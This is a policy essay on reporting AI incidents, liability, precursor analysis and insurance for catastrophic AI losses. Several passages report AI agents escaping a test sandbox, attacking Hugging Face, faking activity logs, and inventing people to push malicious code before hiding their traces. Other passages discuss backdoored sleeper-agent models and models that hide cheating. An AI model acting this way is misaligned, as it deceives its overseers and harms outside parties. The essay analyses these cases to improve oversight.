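New York's reporting deadline is stricter than California's in two ways. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by delaying a decision about whether one has. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip. If the tip had counted as an incident under either law, nine days would have met California's deadline but missed New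 York's.

In both states, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face these fines, which are small for companies of that size. Smaller frontier developers must also report. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, gives victims no right to sue over a missing report.

### Near misses and small harms that add up

Both states require a report when a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites this exclusion as one reason OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI's test measured hacking rather than deception, and Mission Local notes that the agents faked parts of their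 activity logs. A developer could still argue that the faked logs did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement first and has reasons to be lenient with itself.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria for when an incident should be reported to the authorities and tested them on ten cases. One gap they identify in existing laws is that most require a report only after confirmed harm, which a developer often can't observe. A developer may see its model help someone with a biological weapon but not what that person does next. International health rules avoid this problem for smallpox by requiring governments to report even a single case.

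Existing AI laws also assess each incident alone. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 fake sexual images an hour of people who had not consented. One such image might not reach the threshold for a serious incident, but together they plainly do. European financial regulators already make banks count computer failures that share a cause as one incident. Under a similar rule for AI, a thousand limestone floors ruined by one faulty update would count as a single large incident. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose also have gaps, since those criteria excluded an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin.

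OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The two AI bills that Governor Newsom signed in September concern independent auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), not what developers must report. Illinois has gone further by combining a 72-hour reporting rule with compulsory audits. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), that law takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

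### What the public and competitors learn

Nobody outside government can yet judge how well these laws work. In California, developers and members of the public file confidential reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

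The summary may not settle that. If it lists no incidents, there may have been none, or companies may have kept them quiet or decided they fell below the threshold. If it lists two or three, any useful detail could reveal which developer was involved, because there are so few frontier developers.

Developers can also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Members have agreed to share information about security flaws, attacks on their models and dangerous capabilities. The details of how they use the agreement are unclear, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). At best, it lets one developer check its own test environments after a competitor's have failed, but insurers and most deployers would learn nothing from it.

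Employees are a check on companies that classify an incident too leniently. SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the protection also covers reports that a company has violated SB 53, which would include failing to report an incident.

### What public databases count

Most public information about AI incidents comes from the press. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media and defines incidents as events that caused actual harm. The same event can therefore appear in one collection and not the other.

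Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled when repeated failures count as one incident. If an update makes a retailer's chatbot ruin 20 washing machines a day for ten days, a database could record one incident or 200.

Even with a consistent definition, incident counts can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. In the invented example below, a chatbot becomes safer while its incident count triples.

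| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harmful errors per million conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful errors | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that reach the news | 2 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Cases in the database | 20 | 60 |

Reported AI incidents can increase even when a system becomes safer. Suppose a chatbot's risk per conversation halves in its second year, but people use it three times as much and journalists become twice as likely to write about its mistakes. The number of reported incidents would then triple. Reports can also fall when the number of incidents doesn't. Once invented court citations became common, another lawyer's fine was hardly news, so a falling count could mean only that the press was covering fewer cases.

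Press reports also favour failures that outsiders can see, such as car crashes. Schwarcz and Wolff note that when a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. The count of more than 10,000 incidents that Shaffer Shane cites comes from news outlets and has the same limitations. It shows that many kinds of failure occur, but an insurer could not use it to work out how often.

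Companies can count failures in their own systems more accurately, though not perfectly. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

### What an investigator needs

Preventing similar incidents requires knowing why the first one happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation and identifies three types of cause. System factors are choices in an agent's training and design. Contextual factors include its instructions, its tools and the information it encounters. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent perceives, understands, decides or acts. An incident can involve all three, and each may need a different fix.

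Take the earlier case of the agent that paid fake repair invoices from 30 strangers.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would test it | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded finishing payments more than checking them | Training records and access to the model | The developer |
| The invoices contained hidden instructions | A log of everything the agent read and did | The company using the agent |
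| The agent mistook those instructions for its employer's | The agent's written reasoning | The developer or the company using the agent |
| The payment tool allowed larger transfers than the job needed | The tool's permissions and records | The bank or a software supplier |

A newspaper story or a report under SB 53 would contain almost none of this. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep the fuller records and give investigators access on request. That seems more practical than sending everything to a regulator, because the logs may contain customers' private information.

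Even with complete records, investigators may be unsure what caused an incident. After ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, which had each seemed beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment which found that penalising models for writing about cheating could lead them to hide the cheating.

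### How lawsuits discourage written records

Suppose the company with the invoice agent writes an honest review. In it, the company admits that managers knew in March that the agent paid new payees without any check, and that they postponed the repair to save money. A landlord's lawyer could use the review as very strong evidence of negligence. If the company had told its insurer that a person approved such payments, the insurer might also use the review to refuse the claim.

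Companies often respond by putting a lawyer in charge of the investigation. In the United States, legal privilege generally lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, and a related rule protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. The protection is not reliable. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing over the breach, even though the bank's lawyers had hired the firm. Because a court may order a report's disclosure, the safest choice from a lawyer's point of view is not to have one written.

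This is partly why cyber insurers' files often lack a record of customers' safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the insurers themselves supply the lawyers. An insurer can therefore pay for advice that deprives it of the information it needs to price the next policy. Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability for AI to have a similar effect, with insurers helping customers limit what they owe without making their systems much safer.

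Reporting a safety problem can be risky for a company well before an accident. If David Sacks is right, insurers could sometimes refuse directors' and officers' cover because of a problem that staff had reported internally, even in an engineer's email to a manager.

The state reporting laws give developers only limited protection when they report incidents. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a journalist cannot get them from the state, but an injured person can still demand the developer's copy in a lawsuit. New York's office must also consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue developers.

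### Aviation's answer

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood its clearance and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew on the same approach descended too early and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a programme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to a database that anyone can search. According to CSIS, the programme receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

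The FAA also generally waives the fine or suspension if a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, though it can still record the violation. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

Such protection can weaken accountability, because people who broke the rules escape a penalty by reporting what they did. In aviation the effect is fairly small, since a near miss usually leaves nobody to compensate and the victims of a crash can still sue. Accountability would suffer much more if an AI company could avoid paying for 200 ruined washing machines by reporting them.

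A greater difficulty for AI is that leniency encourages pilots to report partly because they expect to be caught, since air traffic controllers watch them on radar. A developer whose agents misbehave inside its own network has little reason to expect anyone to notice, so leniency gives it less reason to report. Pilots can also report their own mistakes without asking permission, whereas a company's report would normally go through its lawyers. A system closer to aviation's would accept confidential reports directly from engineers.

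### A shared database for AI

CSIS proposes an AI incident database with two tracks, run by the standards agency NIST. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, in return for confidentiality and some legal protection. A new law would require them to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Separating the tracks makes sense because Wei and Heim found that learning from incidents and holding companies to account tend to require opposite designs.

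Like NASA, NIST does not punish anyone, but it would have more trouble offering legal protection to those who report incidents. The FAA could promise leniency because it imposed the penalties itself. NIST cannot stop state attorneys general, other federal agencies or a customer whose property was damaged from taking legal action. CSIS argues that the voluntary track needs no legislation, but without a statute NIST could offer little beyond confidentiality.

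Congress has already created a narrower protection for reports of cyberattacks. A 2022 law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks, and it bars courts from admitting the report, or drafts written solely to prepare it, as evidence. The original logs and emails get no new protection. A similar rule for AI would let the company with the invoice agent explain its mistake candidly to NIST, while the landlords would keep their right to the underlying records. The rule would not protect the internal review, which the company would write for its own use.

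CSIS also argues that sharing AI failures is safer than sharing software flaws, because an attacker learns nothing useful from a report that an AI system made up a medical code or approved a fraudulent invoice. This is true of the medical code, but a detailed report on the invoice could teach other criminals how to write one that the system will approve, so NIST would sometimes have to warn affected companies privately before publishing.

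The proposal has broad support, including from Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical of insurers, and from the insurance start-up AIUC, which would benefit from the data. But AIUC and its co-authors favour voluntary reports, while Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require them.

CSIS expects that insurers could eventually use the database to estimate how often AI systems fail. Voluntary reports alone cannot provide that figure. NASA warns users of its aviation database that the number of reports does not measure how often an event happens, because nobody knows what share of pilots report it. Forty reports of wrongly paid invoices would suggest a much higher failure rate if the agents had handled 10,000 payments than if they had handled 10 million. NIST could ask each company how much it uses its system and require complete records from a random sample of companies, though some would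 object that those numbers are trade secrets.

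## Whether small failures warn of large ones

A shared database of AI failures would mostly fill up with small ones, such as wrongly paid invoices. Supporters want to collect them partly because they expect small failures to give warning of much larger ones. That argument has four premises:

1. Small and large failures share causes.
2. Somebody records the small failures.
3. The record reaches someone who is able to remove the cause.
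4. That person acts in time.

A warning is useful only if all four conditions hold. If each held in 80 per cent of cases, independently of the others, only 41 per cent of large failures would come with a useful warning.

### The accident triangle

The idea that small accidents predict large ones comes partly from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers. In 1931 he reported, based on claim files and factory records, that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many concluded that reducing the accidents at the bottom would reduce those at the top in proportion.

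Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his files have not survived. He also meant it to describe repeated accidents of one kind, such as the same person slipping on the same floor. A factory that halves the number of cut fingers but neglects its boilers should expect as many boiler explosions as before. National figures are consistent with this. Between 2010 and 2019, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell by a fifth, from 3.5 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of fatal injuries barely changed, from 3.6 to 3.5 per 100,000.

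BP's refinery in Texas City is the best-known example of a major hazard at a site with good injury figures. In March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had treated the site's low injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. But that rate mostly measured slips, falls and cuts, which have little to do with hazards such as an overfilled tower.

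The refinery had produced more relevant warnings. In the ten years before the explosion, the same vent system had released clouds of flammable vapour near the ground several times, but none ignited. These releases had little effect on the injury rate because they hurt hardly anyone, but they involved most of the same events as the explosion that later killed 15 people. Some small failures at Texas City did share causes with the large one, but BP was watching the injury rate instead.

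An AI company could likewise halve its chatbot's wrong answers and learn nothing about whether its agents can get out of a test environment.

### Measuring how close each event came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to avoid this problem by estimating how close each event came to disaster. Its precursor programme, described in *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, starts with the event reports that nuclear plants must file. Staff discard the trivial ones. For each of the rest, they use a computer model of the plant to estimate how likely it was, given what had already gone wrong, that the remaining safety systems would also fail and the reactor's core would be damaged.

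Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and the plant needs at least one of its two diesel generators to keep the core cool. If each generator has a 1-in-50 chance of failing, independently of the other, both fail one time in 2,500. If one is already under repair when the storm arrives, the chance of losing all power is 1 in 50. The plant might come through either storm unharmed, and a simple count of incidents would treat the two as identical, even though the plant was 50 times more likely to lose its cooling when a generator was under repair.

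Adding up these probabilities gives an estimate of how often accidents should happen, so the regulator can find out that something is wrong without waiting for an accident. If plants have 40 precursors a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of escalating, the expected number of accidents is 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years.

American plants do far better than in this example. The NRC calls a 1-in-1,000 event "significant" and generally starts counting precursors at one in a million. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how staff selected 24 of 165 event reports from 2024 for closer analysis and identified nine precursors among them. They found a tenth through an inspection.

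The number of precursors can still mislead. Suppose 39 of the 40 events have only a 1-in-100,000 chance of escalating and the last has a 1-in-25 chance. The total is still about 0.04 a year, but nearly all of it comes from one event. Real figures are almost as lopsided. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) attributes 93 per cent of the total for 1975 to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Taylor's figures also show that the most dangerous precursors became rare in the 1980s while mild ones kept happening at much the same rate, so anyone counting only mild events would have missed the improvement.

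The estimates are also uncertain because they depend on the model of the plant. An early precursor study, summarised by NRC (1982), put the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). A study by INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, concluded that this was thirty times too high, according to a letter released by NRC (1983). INPO assumed that repairs made after earlier accidents would work. It also included reactor-years up to 1982 but left out precursors from 1979 onwards, which was bound to lower its estimate.

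Precursor analysis is more dependable as a guide to what needs repair. Hunter notes 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, matching the highest count for any three-year period in the programme's history. The increase is not statistically significant, but it gives inspectors a specific type of equipment to check.

After an incident, AI companies could ask, as nuclear engineers do, what else would have had to go wrong for it to become a disaster. Estimating how likely that was would be harder. Engineers can make such an estimate for a reactor because they know how its pumps and valves are connected and roughly how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI agent, so putting the chance at 1 in 1,000, for example, would be mostly guesswork.

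### Extrapolating from the size of past losses

Another approach looks only at how losses are distributed by size and ignores their causes. In many fields, large losses roughly follow a power law, in which the number of losses bigger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*. The exponent *a* determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger.

Suppose losses from AI incidents follow a power law with tail exponent *a*, and 1,000 incidents a year each cost more than $100,000. A loss of $1 billion is 10,000 times as large, so the expected number of incidents a year above that size is 1,000 divided by 10,000^*a*.

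| Exponent | Incidents a year above $1 million | Average wait for one above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 years |

For the same 1,000 incidents, a billion-dollar loss is something to prepare for now if the exponent is 1, but would probably never happen if it is 2.

Estimating the exponent requires good data. If only 25 of the 1,000 incidents have a published cost and the estimate comes out at 1, the statistical uncertainty runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. Across that range, the expected number of $1 billion losses falls from four a year to one every 400 years. Companies also settle many cases in secret, and newspapers tend to ignore small losses, so the 25 known costs would not be a fair sample.

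With the costs of all 1,000 incidents, the range would narrow to one every 6 to 17 years, provided that the same law holds for losses far larger than any in the data, which it may not. If every incident in the data is a wrongly paid invoice, the largest possible loss is whatever was in the bank account, and a billion-dollar loss might be impossible. Or a billion-dollar loss could come from a cause that has never produced a small one, and the extrapolation would then greatly underestimate the risk.

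### Warnings that never arrive

Understanding a small failure does not help prevent a large one if nobody passes on the lesson. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, shut off the emergency cooling water too early. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power, and someone noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at the reactor's designer understood the danger and wrote memos urging the company to warn other plants. The warning had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island by March 1979, when a valve of the same kind stuck open there. They also cut back the cooling water, and about half the core melted.

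Someone recorded the small failure at Davis-Besse and worked out its cause, which doesn't usually happen with AI failures. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, whereas older high-risk industries track them as a formal part of detecting problems. They also point out that automatic monitors can produce so many alerts that checking them becomes a burden. Engineers who have dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

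Formal criteria for passing on warnings can fail too. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten cases, including a credible sign of danger to the public that nobody had escalated. It would not have been escalated under their criteria either.

### Near misses that reassure people

People who do receive a warning may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one of a series of experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made several questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and others that it had escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly, and well above the one whose mission had failed.

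In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might damage it. Everyone had the same information about the odds of damage, but those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms felt, without good reason, that the danger was smaller and were more willing to drive on.

NASA made a similar mistake with the space shuttle. Pieces of foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to see this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and all seven astronauts died.

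Later experiments suggest a partial remedy. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people who heard that a house had come through earlier hurricanes undamaged became less inclined to protect it. They became more careful if they also heard how close the damage had come, for example that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car. An incident report is therefore more likely to change behaviour if it explains what nearly happened. For example, it is reassuring to read that a spam filter caught Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police, but less so if the report adds that nobody at the company noticed the tip for 72 days.

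### Whether insurers' prices contain a warning

An insurer that expects more accidents should charge more, so people who never see an incident report could in principle learn of a growing risk from rising premiums. The strongest evidence for this comes from nuclear power. Trout reports that American insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate was one every 20,000, and that the insurers proved more accurate.

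Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, worked out that estimate from the insurers' prices, as the insurers never published it. The average liability premium in 1981 was $380,000 per reactor. About 30 per cent went on expenses, leaving $266,000 for claims. If a large accident would cost the insurers $92.5 million, that would pay for one about every 350 reactor-years. After comparing this with property insurance and allowing for refunds and investment income, Chernick and colleagues settled on roughly 1 in 400 reactor-years, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

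Insurers set these premiums after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Chernick and colleagues counted 416 reactor-years of experience with large American reactors, including that one accident, so the insurers' price matched what had already happened. Elsewhere Trout dates the insurers' accuracy to "at least as early as the 1970s", but a study of premiums from 1973 gave a much lower figure, 1 in 1,700. That is still about twelve times the official estimate, which is to the insurers' credit, though the figure came from a method that Chernick and colleagues rejected.

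The official study also estimated only how often a core would melt, while the premiums covered any accident that led to very large claims. An accident can lead to such claims without melting the core, so the insurers' estimate should have been higher even if both sides had agreed on the likelihood of a meltdown.

Later experience does not clearly favour the insurers either. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear accidents, counts 11 meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or one in about 1,300. On that count, the insurers' estimate was too high by a factor of three and the official study's was too low by a factor of 15. But a stricter count of core-melt accidents gives about one in 3,700, which is closer to the official figure. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another meltdown, while the insurers' rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about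 ten. Reactors also became safer after Three Mile Island, so this does not prove that the insurers' estimate was wrong at the time. Trout cites a 1992 memo by Taylor as proof that the insurers were right, but the memo is about whether the risk was falling, and in it Taylor warns that the absolute level is very uncertain.

The official study was overconfident, and insurers were right not to price their policies on it. According to the NRC's own history, the study's summary presented very low probabilities with more assurance than the data justified. But the 1981 premiums show only that insurers could learn from an accident, not that they could predict one.

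Differences between customers' premiums may be more informative than the general level of premiums. According to Trout, nuclear insurers inspect each site and add a surcharge for the worse ones. These surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. A town could therefore learn something about the safety of a nearby reactor if its operator pays a surcharge that other operators do not.

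Insurance prices give little warning of dangers that insurers have not thought of. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. After the September 11 attacks, the price of each dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout reasonably concludes that insurers price catastrophes fairly well when they recognise the risk and fail badly when they don't. But early warnings are most valuable for dangers that nobody has recognised.

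The recent exclusions for AI are also hard to interpret, because an insurer may exclude AI when it can't estimate the risk as well as when it has found the risk to be high. CSIS attributes the exclusions to information asymmetry, since insurers cannot see enough of how their customers use AI to price it. For example, an insurer might think that a shop's chatbot could cost it anything from $50 to $5,000 a year. It may exclude the chatbot even if the true figure is $50, because it can't tell this shop from the expensive ones.

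### Which recent AI failures are precursors

One way to sort AI incidents is to ask the precursor question: which larger failure could have the same cause, and what prevented it this time? The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published one of the clearest examples.

In July 2026 AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, running it 122 times with seven models. It deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when somebody challenged it in public,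 it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but considers that agents sometimes came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Agents misbehaved in ten of the 122 runs, or 8 per cent, but this does not estimate how often they misbehave in ordinary use, because customers do not normally get these models without filters. The rate also varied greatly by model: nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the other 44. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort.

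The causes are more informative than the rate. Mistakes in the instructions led some of AISI's agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its limits. Impossible tasks also preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic blames most of its cases on models working around obstacles. Three organisations with different tests and models found similar behaviour within a few months, which is the best evidence so far that AI failures of different sizes can share a cause. Obstacles don't explain every case, since some of AISI's agents exceeded the challenge's limits even when they had the instructions they needed.

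| Event | Larger failure with a similar cause | What limited the harm | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test runs | Agents slip malicious code into software that millions use | People who distrusted the code | Precursor |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Agents attack a hospital or power company | Hugging Face contained the attack | Precursor, and serious in itself |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | An agent interferes with outside systems for months unnoticed | A spam filter | Mild precursor |
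| ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 | One update gives dangerous advice to everyone at once | OpenAI restored the old version | Precursor |
| Air Canada's wrong fare advice | None that is obvious | A tribunal ordered compensation | Ordinary error |
| Invented court citations | None that is obvious in court | Judges and opposing lawyers check citations | Ordinary error |

These are judgements, and some depend on the setting. A model that invents a court case might also invent the dose of a drug. An opposing lawyer has good reason to check the case, but a tired nurse at night may not check the dose. The same fault could therefore be an ordinary error in a law firm and a precursor in a hospital. Ordinary errors also deserve attention in themselves, because a thousand ruined floors are expensive even if nothing worse follows.

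AISI responded quickly to one warning but not to an earlier one. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. Four days before the activity began, OpenAI had announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its reasoning was much like that of the participants who drove the rover into the storm because it had survived the last one. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests while they run.

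Some harms do not fit this method because they are not discrete events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Many of them would presumably show these signs without ChatGPT, so the number alone doesn't measure how much harm ChatGPT causes. Bank fraud is also continuous, so banks investigate when losses rise above an agreed level. If the share of ChatGPT users showing such signs doubled in the month after an update, that would be a warning even if no single conversation stood out.

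### Failures that might give no small warning

A system can work perfectly until rare conditions make every copy fail together. On 29 February 2012, Microsoft's cloud service Azure suffered a worldwide outage because its software tried to create security certificates valid until 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist. Azure had gone on sale two years earlier, and no leap day had occurred since then to cause a smaller failure. An AI model that thousands of companies use could have a similar weakness, for instance in how it reacts to a financial panic unlike any in its training data.

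New abilities can also appear without an earlier incident. If a model is not quite good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, that person fails and tells nobody. The next model may be good enough. Developers could detect this by testing each model before release, but there would be no earlier accidents for insurers to count or databases to record.

The hardest case is a model that behaves well until the stakes are high. Suppose one model is reliable, and another has its own goals but acts on them only when it has a good chance of getting away with something important. Both would complete a million routine tasks without misbehaving, so a company couldn't tell from that record which model it had. The record would still be strong evidence that the model doesn't misbehave at random.

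Nobody has shown that a deployed model behaves this way, but researchers have deliberately built simple versions. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it was 2024. Anyone who tested these models only with the earlier date would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

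Testers can try to provoke such a model by staging a situation in which misbehaviour seems advantageous. This works only if the model takes the situation to be real, which is hard to establish even afterwards. AISI has reviewed the records of all 122 runs and still cannot say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

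## Why very large and widely shared losses exceed what markets can handle

Some failures would cause more harm than anyone could pay for. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The expected harm is $500 million a year, so the measure is worth $250 million a year to society. But the developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year, and the measure saves it $10 million. If the measure costs $100 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

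The judgment-proof problem usually concerns small firms, such as the freight broker with $1 million to lose, but a large enough catastrophe would leave almost any company unable to pay the damages it owes. Stricter rules and multiplied damages don't help, because a court can't collect money the company doesn't have.

### A company can lose only what it has

The measure becomes more attractive as the developer has more to lose.

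| What the developer has at stake | Yearly value to it of halving the chance | Would it pay $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion in assets | $10 million | No |
| $20 billion in assets and $20 billion of insurance priced by risk | $20 million | No |
| $230 billion in assets | $115 million | Yes |
| $500 billion or more in assets | $250 million | Yes |

A small effect works in the other direction. If a company spends money on safety and then goes bankrupt anyway, that money would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the safety cost its owners nothing. Trout cites work by the economist Randolph Beard showing that this can make poor companies more careful than the simple theory predicts. For a 1-in-1,000 disaster, though, it reduces the owners' expected cost of safety by only a tenth of one per cent.

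Trout used to treat judgment-proofness as the AI industry's main problem, as Weil does, but has since changed position. Trout now considers which companies could survive a $20 billion bill. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, but many start-ups could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and about Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion.

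Anthropic would now pass this test easily. It held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its November stock market listing and private share sales brought in more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A little of that went to its founders. The total is more than $230 billion, minus whatever the company has spent since June.

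Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company, not because it is the most harm an AI system could do. A company that passes the test could still be unable to pay $500 billion. Anthropic, for example, has already agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. If it went bankrupt, the cloud companies would claim alongside the victims.

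The owners' potential losses also differ from what victims could collect. Anthropic's listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. After a disaster, much of that value might disappear before any court ruled, because customers left or a government shut the models down. The risk of that loss gives shareholders a reason to be careful, which the table leaves out, but victims couldn't collect the lost value as compensation.

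A rich developer might still neglect safety if it fears losing to a competitor. Suppose the measure also delays a new model by three months, which adds one percentage point to the chance that a competitor takes the whole market and ruins the developer. For the developer with $20 billion, the delay costs an expected $200 million, while the measure saves $10 million. With $500 billion, the delay would cost $5 billion and the measure would save $250 million. Both figures grow in proportion to the developer's wealth, so its decision stays the same. Most of the cost of the delay is not a loss to society, because customers would buy from the competitor instead.

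This is roughly why Trout thinks competition distorts developers' decisions more than a shortage of assets does. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority, though the survey is only evidence of opinion. The argument is convincing for accidents that cost $20 billion. For much larger ones, competition and developers' inability to pay the full damages both weaken the incentive to take care, and fixing one problem would leave the other.

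### How much cover developers can buy

OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which drew on the Financial Times. CSIS was still using that figure in 2026. Insurance of that size would cover 0.06% of a $500 billion loss.

George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it. In the version carried by the Hindustan Times, he said that such cover "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in presenting the market as underserved, but insurance brokers say much the same. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company.

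Developers' ordinary policies also cover less of a catastrophe than their stated limits suggest. Trout expects them to exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. The policies limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake, even if it leads to many claims. If a company has a limit of $5 million per claim and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50.

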